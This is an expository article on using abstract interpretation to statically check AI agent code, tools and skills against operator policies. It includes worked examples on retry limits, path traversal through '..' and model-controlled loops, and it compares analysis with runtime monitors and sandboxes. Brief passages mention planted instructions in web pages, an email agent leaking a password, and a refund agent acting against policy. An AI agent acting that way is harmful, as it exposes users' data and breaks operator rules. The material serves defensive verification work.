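# Static analysis of AI agent code by abstract interpretation

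## What agent code is, and what is checked before it runs

Static analysis examines a program without running it. Developers use it to find bugs and security holes before the program is released. One method is abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. An analyser replaces actual values with summaries, such as "a number between 0 and 10" or "any file name", and uses them to calculate a bound on everything the program could do.

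An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out its requests, so that it can edit files, run commands or send messages as well as write text. A program carries out each of these actions, and an analyser can examine that program before it runs. Some people do this to find actions that a policy prohibits, such as sending customer records to an outside server, and others to find ordinary bugs, such as a loop that never stops.

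An agent has no single body of source code, so it is less obvious what "the program" is. Its behaviour comes from prompts, tool definitions, stored memory, workflow code and policies, in several languages, and the agent writes some of this material itself during the run. Barke and Murali (2026) start from this observation in *Agents as Software*, which proposes a research agenda for applying programming-language methods to agents.

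### The parts of an agent

The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file on its own. An ordinary deterministic program around it, called the harness, does that for it. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the harness provides the tools and manages the text that the model sees.

A tool is a function that the harness provides to the model, with a name, a description in plain language and a schema for its arguments. Some tools come with the harness, and others come from outside programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents.

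Skills are a looser kind of extension. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a directory that holds a file of instructions for the model and, optionally, scripts for the agent to run. The agent starts with only a short description of each skill and loads the full instructions when a task needs them.

Developers can also write workflow code, which fixes the sequence of steps in advance. For example, the code might call the model to classify a complaint, look up the order, retry if the lookup fails, and call the model again for a reply. In some designs, the model instead writes a plan, which is a whole program of tool calls that an interpreter executes.

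*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md. The harness assembles a prompt from its general instructions, the list of tools with their schemas, a description of the current permissions, the current folder and, last, the user's message. It sends this prompt to the model, which can return either a final message or a request for a tool call. Here the model requests the "shell" tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final message, which ends the turn.

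Nobody had written `cat README.md` before the user typed the request. The code of the shell tool did exist, but an analysis of that code alone can conclude only that it runs whatever command it receives. The informative moment comes after the model has returned the command and before the harness has executed it. For other parts of the agent the useful moment comes much earlier:

| Part | Who writes it | When an analyser can first read it |
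|---|---|---|
| Harness and workflow code | The agent's developers | Before the run |
| Tools | The agent's developers or outside suppliers | Before the run, if the supplier publishes the code |
| Skill scripts | The skill's author | Before the run |
| Plans | The model | During the run, before the plan's first tool call |
| Shell commands | The model | During the run, moments before execution |

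An analysis before the run can take minutes, and developers can repeat it at every release, but it has to account for every argument the model might later supply. An analysis of a single command can use the command's actual text, but it must be quick because a user is waiting for the result.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server may change its list of tools over time, and it sends the client a description of each tool, not necessarily the code. The protocol requires clients to treat a tool's annotations about its own behaviour as untrusted unless they trust the server. An analysis that relies on such an annotation can therefore be trusted only if the supplier described the tool accurately.

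Skills have a different gap, between the document and what the agent does with it. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) recorded 144 commands that an agent executed while following real skill documents, and found only 2 of them word for word in those documents. Their company makes a product that checks commands at run time, so they have a commercial interest in this result, and a command that differed only in a file name would not have counted as a match. Still, a scan of a skill's instructions examines different text from the commands that run.

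### Why the model itself stays outside the analysis

An analyser relies on the meaning that a programming language assigns to each instruction. The weights of a language model are numbers without such meanings, and nobody has rules for deriving from them the set of texts the model could produce in a given situation. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) therefore splits a skill into two parts. It treats the scripts as deterministic programs open to ordinary analysis, and the model as an "adversarial non-deterministic oracle", meaning the analysis assumes the model may return anything its interface allows, including the worst possible output.

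Because the analyser assumes that the model can output anything, its conclusions still hold when the model misunderstands the task or when an attacker has planted instructions in a web page it reads. The assumption also makes the analysis less precise, to a degree that depends on the surrounding code. If a workflow asks the model for a next step and passes the answer straight to a shell, the analyser must assume that any command could run. If the workflow first checks that the answer is "approve", "reject" or "escalate", and stops on anything else, the analyser has only three continuations to follow.

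### Effects, policies, prohibited actions and bugs

An effect is something a program does to the world outside it, such as writing a file or sending data over a network. Adding two numbers is not an effect.

A policy defines which effects, or sequences of effects, an agent may have. The operator, the person or organisation on whose machines the agent runs, sets this policy. Taneja and Weber give the example of a skill whose documentation includes an instruction to download and immediately run an ordinary installation script from a real software company. A small startup may accept this, while a bank may forbid agents to run any unreviewed script from the internet. The script alone does not determine whether running it is allowed, so an analyser needs the policy as a second input.

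A prohibited action is an effect or sequence of effects that the policy forbids. Order matters in Barke and Murali's main example, an agent that handles refunds for a shop. The policy allows the agent to call the refund tool only after the shop has received the returned item, although the call looks identical before and after.

Such a policy is hard to write down. Barke and Murali describe an email agent with a rule about whom it may answer. The agent reads a message, leaks a password and then sends a proper reply. A checker that can describe only reading and sending mail finds nothing wrong. They propose forbidding whatever the policy does not list, which catches the leak but requires the policy to list every legitimate action. Some rules also use terms that no fixed procedure can decide. If a cooking agent is told never to use rotten food, a fallible model has to judge what is rotten, and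 a proof about the agent's code cannot show whether that judgement is right.

A development bug is a fault that the agent's developers introduced unintentionally. The standard example is a retry loop without a limit, where the program keeps repeating a failed request and running up charges for model calls until somebody notices. Anthropic's Claude Code guards against one such loop. When a single file is so large that it refills the model's context after every summary, the harness stops after a few attempts and shows an error.

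Bolin reports that when Codex first supported MCP tools, it did not list them in a consistent order. The model provider can reuse earlier computation only if the new prompt begins exactly as the old one did, so changes in the order forced it to repeat work. No policy forbids an inconsistent order, and a test of only the agent's answers would have passed.

A bug can also arise when two files are each correct on their own but don't match. Barke and Murali give the example of an agent that is prompted to issue refunds but has no tool that reports whether the item was returned. A checker can find this bug only by analyzing the prompt and the tool definitions together. Some bugs are also prohibited actions. For example, an unlimited retry loop that sends an email on each pass is a bug, and many policies prohibit it.

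### Why check before execution

Some effects cannot be undone. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so the user can go back, but Anthropic warns that no such checkpoint exists for actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems. Barke and Murali call an action such as sending an email or disclosing private data a "point of no return", because no later step can repair the run.

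The other reason is that testing covers only some of the possible executions, as *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* notes, so it may miss a faulty one. The problem is worse for agents because the same request can lead to different tool calls on different days, so a passing test is weak evidence even about the request it tested.

Four kinds of check are easy to confuse:

- Static analysis examines program text and draws conclusions about runs that have not happened.
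- Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one.
- A runtime check inspects each action as the agent attempts it and lets it through or blocks it.
- A sandbox is a barrier around the running program that refuses effects outside set limits, whatever instruction caused them.

The refund agent shows how static and runtime checks handle the same rule. In a run that Barke and Murali sketch, the agent looks up an order and learns that the customer has not yet shipped the item back, but requests a refund anyway. A runtime monitor compares the request with the facts gathered so far and blocks it, leaving the agent to ask for confirmation of the return. A static analyser would check the configuration before the agent runs. It would summarise all the states the agent could be in and warn if any path reaches the refund tool before the return is on record. The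 warning would mean that the configuration permits a bad run, which may never happen. The essay is a proposal and contains no measurements of such an analyser.

When the model writes a command in the middle of a run, an analyser can check it before the harness executes it. This is still static analysis, because the analyser does not run the command. The harness may also apply a sandbox, but sandboxes differ in what they cover. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

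### Pattern matching, dataflow analysis and abstract interpretation

Static analysers differ greatly in how much of a program's meaning they take into account. A small tool that lets a model delete a folder brings out the difference:

```python
def clean(folder):
    command = "rm -rf " + folder
    subprocess.run(command, shell=True)
```

The command `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it. Suppose the policy allows deletion inside `/tmp/work` and nowhere else.

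Pattern matching compares the program's text or syntax with a template. A rule that matches the literal text `rm -rf /` finds nothing here, because the dangerous string does not exist until the program runs. Flagging every call to `subprocess.run` with `shell=True` would catch this program, but it would also flag a harmless call that prints the date.

Dataflow analysis follows values through the program. Here it traces `folder`, which the model fills in, through the assignment to `command` and into the call that executes `command`. Taint analysis, the form most common in security tools, reports flows like this one, in which data from an untrusted source reaches a sensitive operation.

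Abstract interpretation computes a summary of the values that each variable can hold at each point in the program. For `command`, the summary is "`rm -rf ` followed by any string", which includes deletions outside `/tmp/work`, so the analyser raises an alarm. If the developer adds a line that stops the function unless `folder` is `/tmp/work/a` or `/tmp/work/b`, the pattern rule still raises an alarm. A simple taint analysis does too, unless someone has configured it to recognise that the new line makes the value safe, because the data still flows from the model to the shell. An abstract interpreter that keeps sets of strings finds two possible commands, both within the policy, and raises no alarm.

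The method's distinguishing feature is that it must cover every run. Cousot (2005), in slides for an industry audience, describes abstract interpretation as working on a superset of the program's real behaviours. If nothing in the superset reaches a forbidden state, the program can't reach one either. An analyser that covers every run is sound, but it raises some false alarms because the superset can contain behaviour that never occurs.

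Writers on agent security often use the term more loosely. Metere calls abstract interpretation the formal core of Semgrep, CodeQL and Pyright, three widely used code checkers. There is some truth in this, because the theory can describe many other methods. Cousot, in *Abstract Interpretation*, lists data-flow analysis and types among the things it can formalise. But a tool does not gain the guarantee just because the theory could describe its method. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), a paper on malicious skills, is closer to practice in associating tools such as Semgrep and CodeQL with pattern matching and database-style queries over code.

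Semgrep's developers do not claim that it is sound. The tool finds bugs with patterns that look like source code, and it has a separate, less fully supported dataflow engine. According to Semgrep's *Data flow overview*, this engine gives "no soundness guarantees", and users should expect both false alarms and missed problems. One listed shortcut is that the engine ignores what `eval`-like functions do to the state of the program. This matters particularly for agents because such functions execute text as code, and an agent may use one to run what its model has just written. A pattern rule can still flag the call to `eval`, but a lack of warnings about what happens after the call is not evidence that the code is safe.

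## How abstract interpretation computes what a program may do

The tool below sends text to a server and then saves a copy. If an upload fails, the tool tries again, making at most three attempts in total. The model supplies both arguments.

```python
def upload_and_save(text, name):
    n = 0
    while n < 3:
        ok = upload(text)
        if ok:
            break
        n = n + 1
    write("workspace/" + name, text)
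```

Suppose the operator's policy allows the tool at most three uploads per run and lets it write files only inside the folder `workspace`. The code obeys the upload limit but breaks the file rule, though someone reading it quickly would probably say that it complies with both. An abstract interpreter can prove the upload limit and will raise an alarm about the files, but only if its designer has chosen summaries that suit both questions.

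### Sets of states

A state consists of a position in the code and the value of every variable at that moment, and a run is a sequence of states. In a run where every upload fails, `n` takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 at the loop test, while in a run where the second upload succeeds, `n` stops at 1. The set of all possible runs is the most detailed description of the program.

Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe the usual first simplification, which is to collect every state that some run can have at each position in the code and ignore the order in which the states came. At the loop head, the point just before the test `n < 3`, the collected values of `n` are {0, 1, 2, 3}. This set answers exactly whether `n` can exceed 3, but it cannot show whether 1 came before 2. Patrick and Radhia Cousot's 1977 paper takes a model of this kind as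 the most concrete level and compares all coarser analyses with it.

A computer could list the values of `n` in this small loop one by one, but not every string that the model might supply for `text`. More generally, Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly decide any non-trivial property of behaviour for every program. Every verification method therefore has some limitation, and *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation* (Miné, 2017) follows a classification of methods by that limitation. Proof assistants are not fully automatic, since a person guides the proof. Model checkers work only on finite or otherwise restricted models. Static analysis by abstract interpretation is incomplete, so it sometimes fails to prove a fact that is true.

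### Intervals as a lattice

The analyser replaces each set of states with a summary from its abstract domain. For numbers, the simplest useful domain is the set of intervals. An interval takes two numbers to store, however many values lie between them.

Intervals have a natural order, written ⊑:

[a, b] ⊑ [c, d] if and only if c ≤ a and b ≤ d

This means that [a, b] lies inside [c, d] and is therefore more precise. The order is partial because some pairs of intervals are not comparable. Miné gives the example of a variable whose actual range is [1, 9]. One sound analysis returns [0, 9] and another returns [1, 10], and neither result is more precise because neither interval contains the other.

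A lattice is a partial order in which any two elements have a join and a meet. The join, written ⊔, is the smallest element that covers both, and the meet, written ⊓, is the largest element that lies inside both. For intervals:

[a, b] ⊔ [c, d] = [min(a, c), max(b, d)]

[a, b] ⊓ [c, d] = [max(a, c), min(b, d)]

The join of two intervals takes the lower of the two lower bounds and the higher of the two upper bounds, and the meet does the reverse. If the intervals do not overlap, their meet is ⊥ (bottom), which stands for "no value". An analyser assigns ⊥ to code that no run can reach. Top, the interval [−∞, +∞], is at the other end of the lattice and stands for "any number".

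### Abstraction and concretisation

Two functions connect the sets of real values with the summaries. Concretisation, written γ, takes a summary and returns every value it allows. Abstraction, written α, takes a set of values and returns its best summary. For intervals of whole numbers:

γ([a, b]) = the set of all whole numbers x with a ≤ x ≤ b

α(X) = [min X, max X]

In addition, γ(⊥) is the empty set and α of the empty set is ⊥. The two functions have to fit together, and the condition for that is the Galois connection:

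α(X) ⊑ s if and only if X ⊆ γ(s)

The right-hand side means that the summary s is safe. The set X lies inside γ(s), so s leaves out none of the values in X. The left-hand side means that s is at least as coarse as α(X). The condition therefore makes α(X) the tightest safe summary of X. For example, if X = {0, 2}, then α(X) is [0, 2]. The interval [0, 5] is also safe but looser, and [1, 2] is unsafe because it leaves out 0.

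Converting the summary back to values gives γ([0, 2]) = {0, 1, 2}, which includes 1, although 1 was not in the original set. If a policy forbade 1, the analyser would raise a false alarm about a program that produces only 0 and 2.

Some useful domains have no best summary. Miné gives the example of a domain that encloses points on a plane in polygons. A disc has no smallest enclosing polygon, because adding a side always allows a tighter fit. The designer then picks some safe polygon and does without α. Soundness requires only γ, because the argument from a superset of the program's behaviour does not use α. Let P be the set of states the program can reach, S the set of states the policy allows, and s the analyser's result.

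If P ⊆ γ(s) and γ(s) ⊆ S, then P ⊆ S.

In words, the program complies if everything its summary allows complies. If part of γ(s) lies outside S, the analysis is inconclusive.

### Transfer functions

The analyser works through the program one instruction at a time, with a transfer function for each kind of instruction. A transfer function takes the summary before the instruction and returns the summary after it. The example needs four of them for `n`:

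- `n = 0` returns [0, 0], whatever came before.
- `n = n + 1` turns [a, b] into [a + 1, b + 1].
- Passing the test `n < 3` turns [a, b] into [a, b] ⊓ [−∞, 2], since `n` is a whole number.
- Failing the test turns [a, b] into [a, b] ⊓ [3, +∞].

Let f be what the real instruction does to a set of values, and g the transfer function. Then g is sound if, for every summary s,

f(γ(s)) ⊆ γ(g(s))

This holds if running the real instruction on any value the old summary allows would give a result within the new summary. Adding 1 to both ends of an interval meets this condition and adds no extra values. Doubling both ends also meets it but can add extra values. For example, doubling 0 and 1 gives 0 and 2, but the new interval [0, 2] also contains 1.

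A composition of sound transfer functions is also sound, so a designer can prove each one correct once, and the analyser can process any program that uses the instructions these functions model. Composing the most precise transfer functions, however, may not give the most precise result. In Miné's example, a program doubles an integer from [0, 1] and keeps the result only if it is at most 1. Only 0 survives, but interval analysis goes from [0, 1] to [0, 2] and then back to [0, 1], although each step is the most precise that intervals allow.

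At `if ok` the analyser cannot determine whether the upload worked, because that depends on a remote server. It follows both branches, and wherever two paths meet, it joins their summaries. In the example, this happens at the loop head, where the failed-upload path meets the path entering from above, and just before the call to `write`, where the two ways out of the loop meet.

### Fixpoints, widening and narrowing

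Let X be the summary of `n` at the loop head. It has to cover the value on entry and also the values that return after a failed upload, and these depend on X itself. The result is an equation with X on both sides:

X = F(X), where F(X) = [0, 0] ⊔ ((X ⊓ [−∞, 2]) + 1)

The right-hand side follows the code. It joins 0, the value on entry, with the result of adding 1 to the part of X that passes the test. An X that satisfies the equation is a fixpoint of F, because another pass through the loop leaves it unchanged. Such an X also covers every run, because it contains the starting value and one more pass from any value in X leads to another value in X.

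The Cousots' paper turns a whole program into a system of such equations. The functions in these equations preserve order, meaning that a coarser input never gives a more precise output. A theorem by Tarski then guarantees that a least fixpoint exists, which is the most precise one. To find it, the analyser can start from ⊥ and apply F repeatedly, which gives [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2], [0, 3] and [0, 3] again. The sequence has stopped changing, so [0, 3] is the least fixpoint.

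If the limit were a million retries, this procedure would take about a million steps, and with no limit it would never finish. The 1977 paper therefore adds ways of approximating the fixpoint in a finite number of steps. Widening, written ∇, compares the old summary with the new one and gives up on any bound that is still moving. Miné, in *A New Numerical Abstract Domain Based on Difference-Bound Matrices*, restates the Cousots' original rule for intervals:

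[a, b] ∇ [c, d] = [e, f], where

- e = a if a ≤ c, and −∞ otherwise;
- f = b if b ≥ d, and +∞ otherwise.

Interval widening keeps the old lower bound if the new one is no lower, and otherwise replaces it with minus infinity. Similarly, it keeps the old upper bound if the new one is no higher, and otherwise replaces it with plus infinity. A widening must cover both of its arguments, and any sequence of widenings must stop changing after finitely many steps. The interval rule meets the second requirement because each bound can jump to infinity only once.

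Widening often overshoots, and narrowing, written Δ, can recover some of the loss. The analyser applies F once more to the widened summary and uses the result to replace infinite bounds only:

[a, b] Δ [c, d] = [e, f], where

- e = c if a = −∞, and a otherwise;
- f = d if b = +∞, and b otherwise.

Finite bounds stay as they are, so narrowing also settles. It is safe because F, applied to a summary that covers every run, returns another summary that covers every run. For the upload tool the whole computation is short:

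| Step | Calculation | `n` at the loop head |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the loop | `n = 0` | [0, 0] |
| Follow one pass | [0, 0] ⊔ [1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Widen | [0, 0] ∇ [0, 1] | [0, +∞] |
| Apply F again | [0, 0] ⊔ ([0, 2] + 1) = [0, 3] | [0, +∞] is safe |
| Narrow | [0, +∞] Δ [0, 3] | [0, 3] |
| Apply F again | F([0, 3]) = [0, 3] | [0, 3] is a fixpoint |

In the fourth row, the loop test cuts [0, +∞] down to [0, 2], and narrowing uses that finite bound. After the loop, `n` is [3, 3] if the test failed and [0, 2] if an upload succeeded. Their join, [0, 3], holds at the call to `write`.

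### Counting the uploads

The policy limits uploads, but `n` does not count them. If the first upload succeeds, the tool has made one call and `n` is still 0. The analyser can add a counter to its own copy of the program, with `c = 0` before the loop and `c = c + 1` right after each call to `upload`. Miné's tutorial describes the same technique for estimating running time, where the program adds one to a variable named `cost` at each step and the analysis looks for an upper bound on it.

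In every real run `c` equals `n` at the loop head, so `c` never exceeds 3. Intervals nevertheless fail to give it any upper bound. Without widening, the summaries at the loop head develop as follows:

| Passes followed | `n` | `c` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 2 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| 3 | [0, 3] | [0, 3] |
| 4 | [0, 3] | [0, 4] |
| 5 | [0, 3] | [0, 5] |

The interval for `n` settles after three passes because the loop test cuts it back each time. No test involves `c`, so its interval keeps growing. Two separate intervals allow every combination of their values, including `n` = 0 with `c` = 3. No run reaches that state, but the analyser cannot exclude it, and from there the loop could run three more times. Widening takes `c` to [0, +∞]. Narrowing does not help, because applying the loop's equations again still gives +∞. The tutorial has a nearly identical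 loop that increases two variables together until one reaches 100. Interval analysis finds that the tested variable ends at exactly 100 but finds no upper bound for the other.

An analyser that uses only intervals would therefore raise a false alarm about the limit of three uploads, however long it ran. To avoid the alarm, it needs a relational domain, which can record connections between variables.

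Miné's difference-bound domain stores constraints of the form x − y ≤ k, where x and y are variables and k is a constant. It can record `c` = `n` as two such constraints, c − n ≤ 0 and n − c ≤ 0. An extra variable that always equals 0 lets it express bounds on a single variable, so n ≤ 3 becomes n − 0 ≤ 3. The analyser keeps the constants k in a table with one row and one column per variable.

On entry to the loop, `n` and `c` are both 0, so their difference is 0. After the call to `upload`, `c` is one larger than `n`. If the upload fails, `n` also goes up by one and the two are equal again. At the loop head, the analyser joins this result with the entry state by keeping the larger constant for each constraint. The constants for c − n and n − c are 0 in both states, so they stay at 0. The upper bounds on `n` and `c` rise from 0 to 1. Widening discards the constraints whose constants grew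 and keeps the others, so both upper bounds are dropped and `c` = `n` remains.

On the next pass, the loop test gives n ≤ 2. Adding this to c − n ≤ 0 gives c ≤ 2, a bound that isn't written anywhere in the program. Miné calls this step closure and computes it with a standard shortest-path algorithm, treating variables as places and constants as distances. After a failed upload, both variables lie between 1 and 3. Joining with the entry state and narrowing then shows that, at the loop head, `c` = `n` and both lie between 0 and 3, which is the final result.

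The loop has two exits. If the loop test fails, `n` and `c` are both 3. If an upload succeeds, `n` is at most 2 and `c` is one larger, so `c` is between 1 and 3. Joining the two cases gives 1 ≤ c ≤ 3. This proves the limit on uploads. It also proves that the tool always attempts at least one upload before it writes the file.

The extra precision takes more time and memory. In interval analysis, both grow in proportion to the number of variables. The difference-bound table grows with the square of that number, and closure takes time proportional to its cube, so a program with 100 variables needs a table of about 10,000 entries and roughly a million steps per closure. A polyhedral analysis can record any linear inequality between variables, but Miné describes its memory use as exponential in the number of variables. He also shows that if the analyser applies closure to the result of every widening,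 the sequence may grow forever, even though each operation is correct by itself.

A small change to the code can make the proof fail again. Suppose the developer counts down instead, with a variable `r` for the remaining attempts that starts at 3 and falls to 0. At the loop head, r + c = 3 now holds, but the difference-bound domain cannot express a constraint on the sum of two variables. Miné, in *The Octagon Abstract Domain*, extends it to constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ k with the same order of computational effort. The octagon domain can record r + c = 3, and with r ≥ 0 that gives c ≤ 3. The two versions of the tool behave identically, but the difference-bound domain can prove the limit only for the version that counts up. Industrial analysers therefore combine many domains. Urban and Miné report that Astrée, an analyser for safety-critical C code such as aircraft software, uses more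 than 40.

### The set of effects

To check policies about actions, the analyser has to summarise the program's effects, most simply as a set. A set is more precise than any larger set that contains it, and the join of two sets is their union. The transfer function for `upload` adds "network send" to the set, and the one for `write` adds "file write". The other instructions in the example don't change the set.

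The set of effects is empty on entry to the loop. After a failed upload it is {network send}, and so is the join at the loop head. A second pass adds nothing, so this is a fixpoint. The set is the same at both exits, and the call to `write` makes it {network send, file write}. The program satisfies a policy that allows both kinds of effect, but the analysis raises an alarm if the policy forbids network access.

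The computation needs no widening, because a set drawn from a fixed list of effects can grow only a limited number of times. Compilers have long used dataflow analysis on such finite domains. According to the 1977 paper, classical algorithms such as Kildall's from 1973 also compute fixpoints, through sequences that happen to be finite.

Because the analyser keeps one set for each position in the code, the sets contain some information about order. The set just before `upload` does not include "file write" on any path, which proves that the tool never sends anything after writing the file. The first simplification discarded all of the run's history, but the effect set, like the counter `c`, keeps a little of it in the state.

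These sets list what may have happened, but some rules depend on what must have happened. For example, the shop agent in Barke and Murali's essay must not issue a refund until the return is on record. To prove such a rule, the analyser can keep a set of effects that have certainly occurred and intersect these sets wherever paths meet. This method is too weak to show that the upload tool uploads before it writes, because at the loop head the intersection of the empty set from the entry with {network send} from the loop is empty. The relational analysis could show this because it found c ≥ 1.

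### The path of the file

"File write" is too coarse for a policy that allows writing in one folder, so the analyser also needs a summary of the path. A string-prefix domain describes a set of strings by the text with which they all begin. For a prefix p:

γ(p) = the set of all strings that begin with p

A longer prefix is more precise. The join of two prefixes is their longest common prefix, so `workspace/a` and `workspace/b` join to `workspace/`. The best summary of any non-empty set of strings is also their longest common prefix, so this domain has a Galois connection. Top is the empty prefix, which allows every string. Joins can only shorten a prefix, so the analysis of a loop reaches a fixed point without widening.

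Tracking only a string's prefix takes little computation but loses a lot of information. In the folder-deleting tool with its added check, a domain of string sets keeps the two permitted commands separate, but the prefix domain merges them into "`rm -rf /tmp/work/` followed by anything", which brings back the false alarm.

In the upload tool, `name` comes from the model, so its summary is the empty prefix. The transfer function for concatenation puts the fixed text in front, and the path gets the prefix `workspace/`. This is correct as a statement about the text. It does not settle which file the operating system will open, because in a path the component `..` means "the folder above". If the tool runs in `/srv/agent` and the model supplies `../../../home/ana/.bashrc`, the path is

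`workspace/../../../home/ana/.bashrc`

The text begins with `workspace/`. The file is a start-up script in a user's home folder, and its commands run whenever that user opens a new shell.

The transfer function for `write` must cover every file that any allowed string could refer to. With enough `..` components, a string that begins with `workspace/` can refer to any file on the disk, so a sound analysis must report "file write, any path" rather than "file write inside `workspace`". The alarm is correct, because an actual run can use the `.bashrc` path and break the policy.

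The developer can repair the tool by working out the real location first and checking that:

```python
root = "/srv/agent/workspace/"
path = os.path.realpath("workspace/" + name)
if not path.startswith(root):
    raise ValueError("outside the workspace")
write(path, text)
```

The function `realpath` returns the full path of a file after removing every `..` and following every link. Its transfer function can therefore mark the result as resolved, but the only known prefix is still `/`. On the branch that passes the test, the prefix becomes `/srv/agent/workspace/`. Because the path is resolved, its prefix limits where the file can be. The analyser can now report "file write inside `/srv/agent/workspace/`", as long as nobody replaces a folder with a link between the check and the write.

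The proof depends on both the mark and the prefix. If the developer had tested the unresolved text for the prefix `workspace/`, the test would always have succeeded and protected nothing. The slash at the end of `root` is also necessary, because without it a file in `/srv/agent/workspace-old/` would pass.

### A loop that the model controls

Suppose now that the developer lets the model decide whether to try again:

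```python
    while ask_model("Try the upload?") == "yes":
```

The rest of the loop stays the same. Since the analysis assumes that the model may return any text, the test can go either way on every pass and no longer says anything about `n`. The equation at the loop head loses the part that came from the test:

F(X) = [0, 0] ⊔ (X + 1)

Widening again gives [0, +∞]. This time F([0, +∞]) is also [0, +∞], so narrowing cannot recover a finite upper bound. The relational domain still proves that `c` = `n` at the loop head, but because `n` has no limit, this does not limit `c`.

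A better domain than intervals could bound `c` in the original loop, but no domain can bound it here. For any number k, there is a possible run in which the model returns "yes" k times and every upload fails. At the loop head, `c` can therefore be any whole number from 0 upwards, and a sound summary has to include all of these values. If we assumed that the model always returns "no" eventually, every run would end, but the count of uploads would still have no upper limit.

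The effect set does not change, because repeated uploads add nothing to {network send, file write}. An analyser can therefore still prove that this version does nothing except send and write, while it cannot prove any limit on how often it sends. The repair is to keep the model's answer and put the counter back beside it:

```python
    while n < 3 and ask_model("Try the upload?") == "yes":
```

A run can continue only if both conditions hold, so the analyser can again restrict `n` to at most 2 on each pass, whatever the model returns. The relational domain then proves a maximum of three uploads, as before. The minimum of one no longer holds, because the model may return "no" the first time.

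## What a sound analysis proves, and where the proof stops

The proof that the upload tool makes at most three uploads is one use of a general theorem. The soundness theorem for an analyser states that, for every program it can analyse, its summary s covers the set P of states the program can reach:

P ⊆ γ(s)

The program therefore complies with a policy whenever everything its summary allows complies.

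The proof of the theorem follows a run one step at a time. The summary for the first line includes the starting state. If the summary for some line includes the current state, then the summary for the next line includes the next state, because the transfer function between them is sound and joins only add states. So the summaries include every state a run reaches, however long it lasts. The proof's only assumption about the real machine is that each instruction does something its transfer function allows. If an instruction does anything else, the proof fails from that step on.

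Other fields use "sound" differently. A sound dynamic analysis, which watches a running program, typically reports only true bugs, whereas a sound static analysis catches all of them (Smaragdakis, 2016, invited talk).

### Why no checker is perfect

A perfect checker would always finish, miss no violation and raise no false alarm. Suppose somebody has written one, called `violates`, which takes the text of a program and returns True if the program sends data to a forbidden host. Then anyone can write this script:

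```python
source = open(__file__).read()      # the text of this script
if not violates(source):
    send("forbidden.example", "hello")
```

The script runs the checker on its own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker returns True, the script ends without sending anything, so the checker has raised a false alarm. If the checker returns False, the script sends the data, so the checker has missed a violation. The only other possibility is that the checker never returns an answer.

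This argument doesn't depend on how the checker works, so every checker for a general-purpose language fails on some script in one of these three ways. Rice's theorem extends the result from sending data to every non-trivial property of what programs do. A designer can avoid the problem by accepting only some programs, such as those written in a language too limited to express the script above.

Bertrand Meyer, a professor of software engineering, points out in an article for Communications of the ACM that the theorem still allows an analyser to give correct answers about particular programs. No analyser can decide termination for every program, but existing ones prove it for very large classes of programs, sometimes with hints from the programmer.

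Soundness alone is easy to achieve. An analyser that returns top for every program is sound, because top allows every state, including all the reachable ones. But it is useless, because it raises an alarm on every program whenever the policy forbids anything.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an operator checks 1,000 skill scripts, of which 10 violate the policy. A sound analyser flags all 10. If it also flags 8% of the 990 compliant scripts, that adds about 79 false alarms. The operator then receives about 89 alarms, of which 10, or 11%, are real. Most alarms are false even though the false alarm rate is only 8%, because compliant scripts outnumber violating ones by 99 to 1.

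Meyer calls the share of real violations among all alarms the precision of the analysis. The table compares the analyser above with three others, all with invented error rates:

| Analyser | Alarms | Real | Precision | Violations among scripts without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "anything is possible" | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | No such scripts |
| Sound, 8% false alarms | 89 | 10 | 11% | 0 of 911 |
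| Sound, 1% false alarms | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 of 980 |
| Unsound, misses 2 violations, 1% false alarms | 18 | 8 | 44% | 2 of 982 |

Precision also depends on what share of the scripts violate the policy, which varies with their source. If 100 of the 1,000 did, the same analyser, which wrongly flags 8% of compliant scripts, would flag all 100 and 72 of the other 900, so 58% of its alarms would be real.

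An alarm from the sound analyser in the second row is weak evidence of a violation, but the absence of one is very strong evidence of compliance. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per script, checking the 89 alarms takes about 15 hours, compared with about 167 hours for all 1,000 scripts. This assumes that the reviewer reads the last alarm as carefully as the first, which Meyer doubts. His rule is that "false alarms kill an analyzer", because users stop reading warnings when most of them are irrelevant.

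To measure precision, someone has to decide by hand which alarms are real. In *Easing Maintenance of Academic Static Analyzers*, Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné (2024) describe a substitute that needs no manual work. Their research analyser, Mopsa, counts the checks it proves safe as well as those that fail. On `fmt`, a standard text-formatting program, it proved 18,616 of 21,368 checks safe (87%) and reported 64 errors and 2,688 warnings. The percentage shows how much of the program the analyser has cleared, but not how many of the warnings are false.

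### What different policies ask of an analysis

"Never send data to this host" and "make at most three calls" are safety properties. A run that violates a safety property does so at a specific step, and no later step can undo the violation. To prove such a property, an analyser needs a superset of the reachable states and a record of any history the policy depends on, such as the counter in the upload example.

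"The tool eventually finishes" is a liveness property. No finite part of a run can violate it, because the tool might still finish later. A superset of the reachable states is not enough to prove it, since a run could stay inside that superset forever. The usual way to prove it is to find a whole-number quantity that decreases on every pass through a loop and cannot fall below zero. In the upload loop, 3 − `n` is such a quantity, starting at 3 and dropping by 1 with each failed upload. The proof also requires every call to `upload` to return, which a network call without a time limit may not do.

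When the model alone decides whether to continue, no such number exists. Developers can often avoid this difficulty by choosing a stricter rule, such as "finishes within 50 model calls", which is a safety property that a counter is enough to prove. Some agents should not finish at all. Stopping would be a fault in an agent that watches an inbox, as it is in Meyer's example of a factory's control system.

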